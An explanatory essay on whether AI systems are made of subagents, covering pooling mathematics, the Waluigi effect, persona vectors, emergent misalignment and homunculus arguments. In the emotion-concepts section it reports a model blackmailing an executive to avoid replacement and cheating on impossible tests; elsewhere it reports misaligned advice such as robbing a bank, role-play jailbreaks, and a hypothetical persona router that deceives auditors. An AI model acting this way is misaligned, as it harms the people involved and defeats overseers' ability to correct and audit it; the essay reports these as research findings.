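Kulveit compares the current study of agents made of subagents to the study of strategy before game theory, when people understood conflict in war and in board games but had no common mathematics for it. One hope is to define what it means for an agent to treat its own parts kindly or to change its values fairly. A composite agent doesn't need to be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society may count as an agent, though a weak one.

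Kulveit doesn't yet have a test for when a group becomes an agent, and in practice asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to the group helps predict its behaviour. One reader objected that a human mind is poorly described as many agents, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The same reader expected the first artificial general intelligence to have separate components that don't behave much like agents. Kulveit expects the many-agent description to fit such a system about as well as it fits a person. Another reader doubted that the same rules would apply at each scale, because large systems in physics often behave in ways that their small parts do not.

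### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned part of this programme into mathematics. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. A language model fits this description because it gives a probability to every possible next token. As in active inference, the distribution describes both what the agent expects and what it favours. Agent *i* values an outcome *o* at its log score:

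*W*ᵢ(*o*) = log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training usually rewards a language model for giving the actual next token a high log-probability. The measure is therefore a natural score for the whole model, but it is a further assumption that any parts the model has can be scored the same way.

To combine several agents, they average the log scores with weights β that add up to 1, then turn the result back into probabilities. This is logarithmic pooling:

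*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*

Dividing by *Z* makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves. The two methods differ most when the members disagree sharply. If two members with equal weights give an outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, linear pooling gives about 0.25, while logarithmic pooling gives about 0.007 before division by *Z*. Under logarithmic pooling, a member that considers an outcome almost impossible therefore comes close to vetoing it.

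Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks. A language model's last layer computes a score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. Any way of splitting the logits into a sum therefore corresponds to a logarithmic pool.

To decide whether a member benefits from joining, Lee and colleagues compare its expected welfare under the whole's distribution with its expected welfare under its own:

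Δᵢ = Σ [*P*(*o*) − *P*ᵢ(*o*)] log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

The sum runs over all outcomes. The member gains if Δᵢ is positive, which happens when the whole moves probability towards outcomes that the member already finds likely. A group is strictly unanimous if every member gains.

This is a slightly odd measure of what an agent wants. A member that gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.2 each would be best off if the first outcome were certain. If the distribution describes the agent's goal, it isn't obvious why the agent should prefer a more extreme distribution.

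### When every member can gain

With only two outcomes, strict unanimity is impossible. If a member gives the first outcome probability *x*ᵢ and the whole gives it *x*, the member's gain is

Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) log [*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)]

A member gains only if the whole is more confident than that member in the outcome the member favours. When two members differ, the whole's probability always lies between theirs, so at most one of them can gain. For example, if two equally weighted members give an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the whole gives it about 0.71. The first member gains about 0.04 and the second loses about 0.12. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

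Linear pooling rules out strict unanimity for any number of outcomes. A mixture of different distributions is more spread out than its members are on average, but the log score rewards concentration. Lee and colleagues show that the weighted average of the members' gains is therefore negative unless the members are identical. They compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator by lottery, which may go badly for everyone who isn't chosen.

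Under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. The trick is to have members that share a first choice but have different second choices, each of which the other members strongly oppose. Two members with equal weights are enough:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Second member | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
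| Whole | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |

Each member nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so the whole becomes more certain of the outcome they both favour. But Lee and colleagues also construct a group whose members are each almost certain of a different outcome, and no choice of non-negligible weights makes all of them better off.

### Splitting the members

A scale-free theory should let subagents have subagents of their own. Logarithmic pooling does, because its weights are exponents, which add. If an agent with weight 0.5 is split into two identical copies with weight 0.25 each, the pooled agent doesn't change, a property called cloning invariance. Two different subagents can also replace the copies, as long as they pool to the original agent.

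This satisfies Kulveit's first requirement, since the whole, its members and their members are all probability distributions. But unanimity at one level doesn't guarantee unanimity at the next. For instance, the first member in the last table is an equal pool of two subagents. One could give outcome 2 a probability of 0.98, and the other could be almost certain of outcome 1. The member still gains from joining the whole, but its first subagent loses heavily, because the whole almost always produces outcome 1. The theory can therefore describe conflicts between levels, as Kulveit wanted. However, whether a group counts as unanimous might depend on how finely someone divides it, even though its behaviour is the same.

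### The whole does not fix its members

The freedom to split members is part of a larger problem. Suppose that an observer knows only that a system gives three outcomes equal probabilities, and wants to know which two members, with equal weights, it consists of. Here are two possible answers:

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Second answer | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | about (0.14, 0.43, 0.43) |

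In the first pair, the products for the three outcomes are 0.5 × 0.2, 0.25 × 0.4 and 0.25 × 0.4, which all equal 0.1. In the second pair, they are all about 0.086. Equal products give equal probabilities after pooling, so both pairs produce the same whole. Infinitely many other pairs do too, because for any first member that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, the observer can calculate a second that cancels its preferences.

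Beyond this example, Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be divided into any number of different members, from two up. An observer can even choose some of the members in advance and then calculate others so that they all combine to give the original distribution. A decomposition of a chatbot that includes a deceptive subagent would therefore not be evidence that the chatbot has one, because a decomposition with an honest subagent in its place would fit the output equally well.

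Requiring every member to gain narrows the choice. Lee and colleagues prove that no agent can gain by joining a whole that treats all outcomes equally, which rules out both pairs above and leaves the uniform whole with no valid decomposition. The requirement also generally rules out members that are all slight variations on the whole. But other wholes still have too many valid decompositions. For example, the whole in the earlier table, about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), also results from pooling (0.8494, 0.15, 0.0006) with its mirror image (0.8494, 0.0006, 0.15), to within rounding. Both of these members also gain, by about 0.17 each. Because the gains change smoothly with the members, there is a continuous range of such pairs around each one.

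Behaviour in a single situation therefore can't identify the members, with or without unanimity. Observing a model in many contexts would help only with a further assumption, such as that the members stay the same while their weights change. The theory describes one step at a time and doesn't make that assumption.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The informal claim is that after developers train a language model to have a trait such as helpfulness, prompts or role-play can more easily elicit the opposite behaviour. In the mathematical version, Luigi is a member with good preferences, and Waluigi is a member whose log-probabilities tend to be high where Luigi's are low.

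If Luigi's weight rises but the whole hardly changes, something must cancel Luigi's extra influence. The second pair in the last table can serve as the two members, with outcome 1 as the helpful response. A third, neutral member assigns equal probability to all three outcomes.

| Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral member's weight | Probability of the helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.333 |
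| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.358 |

Waluigi must gain as much weight as Luigi if the model as a whole has to stay exactly the same. But if the model can change a little, Luigi can gain weight at the neutral member's expense, which just makes the model slightly more helpful.

For small changes, Lee and colleagues give a lower limit on how much Waluigi's weight must rise:

Δβ_W ≥ (δ‖*v*_H‖² − ε‖*v*_H‖) / |⟨*v*_W, *v*_H⟩|

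Here δ is the increase in Luigi's weight, ε is how far the whole may move, and H and W stand for Luigi and Waluigi. A member's profile *v* is its log-probabilities minus their average under the whole. The length ‖*v*_H‖ measures how strong Luigi's preferences are, and the denominator measures how directly Waluigi opposes them. The formula omits a small error term.

This version of the theorem is flawed as stated. It assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed member and that none of the others, including neutral ones, loses weight. But the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi's rises and no other member's falls, Waluigi's has to fall. The more general inequality that Lee and colleagues prove avoids this contradiction by allowing neutral members to lose weight, as in the table. Under that inequality, if the model contains a second member much like Luigi, training can also move weight from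 one to the other without changing Waluigi's weight.

Even where Waluigi's weight must rise, this may not be the effect people have reported. The first two rows of the table describe the same behaviour, and the theorem doesn't cover how the model would respond to a prompt that favours Waluigi. The rise also depends on which members the theorist chooses, and the whole agent doesn't determine that choice.

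Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to make a harmful outcome less likely should first bring out the Waluigi member and then suppress it, instead of only strengthening Luigi. They call this Waluigi shattering. Their reason is that changing the members' weights can move the whole only in certain directions, and a new member may add another. If the existing directions allow a reduction of 0.3 for a given small change, and a new direction at right angles to them allows 0.4, the best combination allows √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

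Waluigi must add a direction that the other members don't already supply. Lee and colleagues state this condition in their appendix but not in the main version of the theorem. With three outcomes, a neutral member and two others whose profiles point along different lines already allow every small change, so a Waluigi would add nothing. The comparison also leaves out what it takes to bring Waluigi out. Ordinary fine-tuning can do more than reweight a fixed set of members, so it may already be able to move the model in the direction Waluigi is supposed to supply.

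Lee and colleagues present these results as a theoretical baseline. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for terms in the mathematics, and don't claim that the members correspond to circuits or personas in any particular model. A developer who wanted to try shattering would first have to find a Waluigi by some other method, because the model's output probabilities are compatible with many sets of members, including some with no Waluigi.

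## Personas and engineered subagents in language models

Since a language model's outputs alone can't identify its subagents, better evidence would have to come from inside the model. A real subagent should have preferences that differ from the rest of the system's and stay the same across situations. An experimenter should also be able to remove it, like a module, without damaging the others.

Two obvious candidates for the parts of an AI agent are personas and engineered subagents. Personas are the characters that a language model can play, each with typical traits and values. Engineered subagents are programs that engineers combine into one agent, such as a planner and the worker models it assigns tasks to. These programs are certainly parts of the agent, but personas may or may not be parts of the network.

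### How researchers find a persona direction

In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

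**v** = mean(**h** with the trait) − mean(**h** without it)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations as it writes (**h** ← **h** + α**v**). If sycophantic responses have average activations of (4, 1) and other responses (1, 1), the vector is the difference, (3, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 then moves an ordinary activation of (1, 1) to (2.5, 1), and a negative α moves it the other way. The vector captures every average difference between the two groups, so if the sycophantic responses are also longer, it may partly represent length.

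*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that persona vectors induce the behaviour they are named after, and that both prompts and training data can strengthen or weaken them. The "evil" vector is not atomic, because it breaks down into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. It represents a trait rather than a whole character.

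### The Assistant and other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to map characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, and collected 1,200 responses for each. They discarded out-of-character responses and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the models' default character, the Assistant, close to the reviewers' end.

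Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles. Steering along it changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

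They also used the axis to keep models in character, with a method called activation capping:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position along it that an activation is allowed to have. If τ is 5, the formula raises a position of 2 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. In two models, capping reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

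Of these results, this one comes closest to selective removal, but it keeps the model near the Assistant instead of removing any one character. The axis also doesn't distinguish between the characters at its far end. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel.

In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant persona while helping with code, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. But each message also depends on the conversation before it, so the model's position could still persist to some extent.

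### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied it at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

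To find out what had changed, they ran an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

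In some tests the latent gave an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

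Wang and colleagues found that different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single latent. Each model seems to have combined several traits, so there may be no single bad persona to remove.

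### Do personas have their own preferences?

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested more directly whether personas are separate. They repeatedly asked two open models to choose between two tasks, and used the choices to give each task a utility. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

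The researchers trained this probe on the Assistant, then applied it while the model played other characters. One was an evil persona, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe tracked only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's utilities. Instead the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but positive.

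Steering gave a clearer result. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other. Across six personas in Gemma, this moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversations, the direction made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect of that kind on the Assistant.

The direction therefore seems to represent something like "what the current character favours". The personas have different preferences but share at least some of the underlying machinery, so removing it would probably disrupt the choices of every persona. The sharing is incomplete, since each probe worked best on the persona it came from. Personas that don't arise from prompting may be more separate.

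### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found similar sharing in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated differences, they also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

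The vectors affected what the model chose. The model compared 64 activities in pairs, and its choices gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Steering towards "blissful" on the text of an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Steering the model towards particular emotions also affected dangerous behaviour. In one test scenario, the model learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a "desperate" vector 5% as long as a typical activation raised this to 72%, and adding a "calm" vector of the same length lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with impossible tests, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often without any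 clear sign of desperation in its text.

The emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and they weren't specific to any character. The model represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's along another, and it used the same directions when the researchers replaced the user and the Assistant with two generic people. The researchers found no persistent activity that stored the Assistant's mood, though the model may still keep track of it by attending to earlier tokens.

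### Are a model's choices consistent?

If a model had one stable set of preferences, there would be less reason to look for several subagents. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argued that such preferences emerge as models become more capable. It used a standard model of choice in which each option has a utility *u* and some random noise σ:

P(A over B) = Φ[(*u*_A − *u*_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Φ converts the result to a probability. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by as much as the combined noise, it is about 84% for the option with the higher utility. Models' choices fitted this formula better as they became more capable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same trend when models chose between real tasks instead of stating which outcome they would prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, and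 these utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made without context and others while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but their exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that treated ten lives in one region as equal to one in another might treat 25 as equal to one in a different context.

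The models also ranked countries differently in different contexts. The rankings differed significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with the earlier trend, because a capable model might be both more consistent within each context and better at adapting to it.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes inconsistencies in models' choices that changes of context can't so easily explain. Someone who prefers ten dollars to a mug should also prefer twelve dollars to the mug. The researchers improved the option a model had chosen and offered the choice again. Even the most capable models were often inconsistent, and consistency did not improve with capability.

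None of this is good evidence for subagents. A single system could choose inconsistently because it is sensitive to wording, and subagents could choose consistently if they had agreed on a compromise. To support a claim about subagents, researchers would have to find the same few sets of preferences in many contexts.

### A part or a state?

A persona may be a state of the whole network, as a trot is a state of a horse. A rider can start or stop the trot, and a sensor on one leg can detect it, but nobody can remove the trot and leave the gallop intact, because both use the same legs. The forum post *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, and this definition fits a state at least as well as a separate part.

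The best evidence for the other reading is the toxic persona latent, a specific direction that researchers can find, strengthen and suppress. This makes it a part in the sense that any feature is, but not a subagent with beliefs and goals. It also activates on villains' speech in ordinary text, so removing it might make the model worse at writing villains.

The speed of recovery also suggests that broad misalignment is a state. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. However, on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

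Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a theory of how a model enters such states. In this theory, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example shifts the model's picture of the Assistant towards the kind of character who would give that response. Someone who slips insecure code into a project is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that kind of person. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same response only shows that the Assistant follows instructions, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

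It is unclear whether personas account for all of a model's goals. At one extreme, the network would be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it would be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, which people often draw as a tentacled monster (a "shoggoth") wearing a mask. In between, a simple router might select which persona to use.

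Their example of a router shows how a set of honest personas could make up a deceptive system. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice until someone mentions the Olympics and then switch to Bob. Neither persona lies, so an auditor examining them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

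One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes even when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, who would flip a coin and ask for help with a harmless dice problem if it landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before Assistant training typically gave both results about equal probability.

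A hidden agent with the Assistant's preferences could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits carrying over into everything the network writes. If a single agent were behind all the personas, they might share a set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a set and found no clear sign of one.

### Societies of thought

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these can read like a discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of two such models with that of several ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, and used another language model to detect signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base.

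The judging model also divided the texts into voices and described their personalities. In the text for one chemistry problem, it found five voices, including a critical one that kept checking the others' assumptions. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers fairly well, but the test doesn't show that the voices it finds in a model's reasoning come from separate mechanisms.

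Kim and colleagues then steered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 with an SAE feature for expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model questioned and checked its work more often. Steering the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

In another experiment, small models were fine-tuned on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then trained further with rewards for correct answers. At one point in the training, a Llama model that had started with dialogues was right about 40% of the time, compared with about 18% for one that had started with monologues.

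Conversation-like reasoning evidently helps these models. But a person working alone may also write "wait, that can't be right", and a feature for surprise is not itself a participant in a debate. To show that the critical voice is a subagent, researchers would have to find activity specific to that voice, remove the activity, and show that the voice also disappears from other problems while the other voices remain. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model contains something like a group or is one mind that simulates a group.

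### Agents built from separate programs

These doubts about whether the parts exist don't apply to an agent that people build from a planner, several workers and perhaps a reviewer. Each component has its own instructions and receives its own messages, even if they all run on the same language model. An engineer can delete one worker and leave the others in place. If decomposition were enough to explain behaviour, the failures of such agents should be easy to explain.

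In 2025, automated methods could not reliably trace a multi-agent system's failure to the agent and step responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best of three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. The models they tried included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and current models may well do better. *DCFA* (2026) proposes a newer method but still describes understanding why and how these systems go wrong as a critical research gap.

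Many of the failures come from how the agents work together. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 runs, 42% of failures were specification problems (such as unclear roles), 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were inadequate checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST now covers 1,642 runs. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't prevent all of these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation.

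Agents that work for different people can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose members keep private information, and lists failures that have no counterpart in MAST, such as a useful capability going undiscovered.

### Failures with no single culprit

Better attribution methods would not settle every case, because some failures don't belong to any one component. Suppose a planner asks a worker to book a flight for 03/04, and the worker may read the date differently from how the planner wrote it:

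| | Worker reads the month first | Worker reads the day first |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes the month first | Right date | Wrong date |
| Planner writes the day first | Wrong date | Right date |

Each component works correctly with a partner that shares its convention, so testing them separately reveals no fault. When the booking is wrong, changing either component's convention to match the other's fixes it, but changing both brings the error back.

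A similar problem arises when a worker makes a mistake and a reviewer misses it. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure, so an investigator who must name one culprit needs a rule, such as blaming whoever erred first. The same log can then lead to different culprits, depending on which rule the investigator picks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that depended on how the agents were arranged. In a group whose members criticised one another's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a chain, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. The paper suggests that engineers may be able to predict which kind of failure a system is prone to from its configuration alone.

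Engineers can read the messages between the components, which gives them a large advantage over someone who studies a neural network. Once both the request and the booking are visible, it is easy to see that the date error occurred because the two conventions don't match. Even an accurate list of the components would leave out that mismatch.

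## Regress and composition arguments

Saying that an AI agent plans well because it contains a planner shows where the planning happens, but it does not explain the planner's own ability. If the planner plans well only because it contains a smaller planner, then the smaller planner needs explaining too, and the series of explanations may never end. Philosophers call such an endless series a regress. They disagree about what it takes for several things to make up one thing, and about whether to attribute what happens to the parts or to the whole.

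### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked a view called the intellectualist legend. On this view, acting intelligently means doing two things: first considering a rule or proposition about what to do, and then putting it into practice. A chef, for example, would have to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking. The argument against the legend runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers what to do, and this guides the act.
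2. Considering what to do is itself an act, which the agent can perform intelligently or stupidly.
3. Only intelligent consideration can make the later act intelligent.
4. So every intelligent act needs another intelligent act before it, without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before acting, yet people do act intelligently.
6. So the first premise is false.

Ryle describes two places where the regress starts. A hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe, and picking it already takes intelligence. Applying the maxim also takes intelligence, because it is too general to cover every detail of the situation. For example, a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a poor general.

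The fifth premise depends on how long each act takes. If the last thought before an action took half a second, the one before it a quarter, and so on, the endless series would fit into one second. But a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so at most about a thousand successive thoughts can fit into a second.

Ryle concludes that intelligence lies in how someone does something, not in a hidden earlier act. A clown who trips on purpose makes much the same movements as a clumsy person, but the clown has rehearsed, trips at the right moment and avoids getting hurt. These are signs of a skill, which is a disposition to act in certain ways, not a hidden event.

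In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet replied that knowledge can guide an act without prior consideration. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, but doesn't stop to think about it. A theorist who accepts this reply can still hold that skill depends on knowing facts, but has to give up the first premise, so the reply doesn't rescue the view that Ryle attacked.

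The regress argument still applies to the claim that reasoning models act intelligently because they write out a plan first. No written plan precedes the plan's first sentence, so something other than a written plan must make that sentence sensible.

### The homunculus argument

A similar argument concerns inner agents instead of prior acts. Suppose someone explains vision by saying that the eye forms an image and something in the brain looks at it. Philosophers call this inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

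1. The theory explains a person's ability to see by giving the person a part that sees.
2. The part now has the ability that needed explaining.
3. If the theory explains the part's ability in the same way, the part must contain a smaller part that sees.
4. That smaller part needs one too, and so on without end.
5. So the theory never explains how anything sees.

The psychologist Fred Attneave answered this argument in 1961. According to passages quoted in Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), he thought that a regress arises only if the homunculus has to do everything. Homunculi could even be nested, provided that each did some work that the one inside it did not.

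The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this into a method in the 1970s. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions first divides the job among imaginary workers, such as one that remembers and one that evaluates. The programmer then divides each worker's job among less clever workers. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes the original account, in which the process ends with workers that only need to be clever enough to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can replace a worker like that, so the explanation no longer relies on unexplained intelligence. Philosophers call this last step discharging the homunculi.

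William Lycan, another defender of the method, described the homunculi as a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the whole. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three conditions in these accounts. The parts' abilities must differ from the ability being explained, they must be simpler, and the division must continue until the abilities are no longer mental.

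For example, suppose a team must find the largest of eight numbers. A manager gives four numbers to each of two assistants and picks the larger of their answers. Each assistant does the same with two clerks, giving two numbers to each. Each clerk compares two numbers and reports the larger. The team makes seven comparisons (four by the clerks, two by the assistants and one by the manager), and no member compares more than two numbers. The team can find the largest of eight because of the way its members pass numbers to one another.

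### Why "simpler each time" is not enough

The reply depends on the series coming to an end, and a series can get simpler at every step without ending. Suppose we could measure how much intelligence each level needs with a single number:

| How the number falls | First few levels | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 each time | 10, 9, 8, 7 | It reaches 0 after ten steps |
| By half each time | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | It never reaches 0, but gets as close as we like |
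| By half the distance to 5 each time | 10, 7.5, 6.25, 5.625 | It never reaches 5, let alone 0 |

One way to guarantee an ending is to require every step to lower the capacity by at least a fixed amount *d*. A capacity of *c* then runs out in at most *c*/*d* steps, rounded up. For example, a capacity of 10 with a minimum drop of 0.5 runs out in at most 20 steps.

Dennett only needs some finite number of steps to lead to jobs that a machine can do, so the intelligence required doesn't have to reach zero. If a machine can do any job that needs less than 1, the halving series is harmless, because it falls to 0.625 at the fourth step. The series that approaches 5 would still be a problem, because the jobs at every level would need more intelligence than a machine could supply.

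*Notes on Compositional Agency* suggests a reading of the biologist Michael Levin's view that all intelligence is collective, on which a system with intelligence *x* has parts with intelligence *x* − ε, where ε is fairly small. On this reading, the difference between agents and other things is gradual. Whether the series of parts within parts ends depends on whether ε can keep shrinking at each level. The notes also report Richard Ngo's suggestion that a part should count as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds to its place in the wider world in ways that serve its purposes. This criterion might end the series of subagents quickly, but the parts below them could still do clever things that need explaining.

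The series doesn't have to fall at every step either. Dennett now thinks that the original account treated neurons too much like obedient clerks. Neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, so in some ways they behave more like agents than the larger brain systems they belong to. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, point out that Dennett still expects to find mindless machinery inside the neurons, such as motor proteins. The levels might then score 10, 6, 3, 4 and 0, a series that rises once but still ends.

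### Objections to the discharge

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett fail to end the regress. In one objection, a homunculus controls two functions, but a smaller homunculus inside it already controls one of them, so the larger one controls only the other. By the same reasoning, if each homunculus has one more function than the one inside it, each controls only one function. Nizami takes this to contradict Attneave's account, but it seems close to Attneave's proposal that each homunculus should add something to the work of those inside it.

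Nizami also objects that neurons are connected to one another and can't be nested like a set of dolls. This objection would matter if the homunculi had to be physically inside one another, but the steps of a calculation can be nested even when the same machinery carries out all of them.

The deeper objection is that both accounts are meant to build intentionality, the property of being about something, out of parts that don't have it. The example of finding the largest number shows that a team can have an ability that none of its members has, but not that this is true of every mental ability. It won't persuade someone who doubts that mindless parts could add up to understanding or consciousness. This objection differs from the regress because it would remain even if the series had only two levels.

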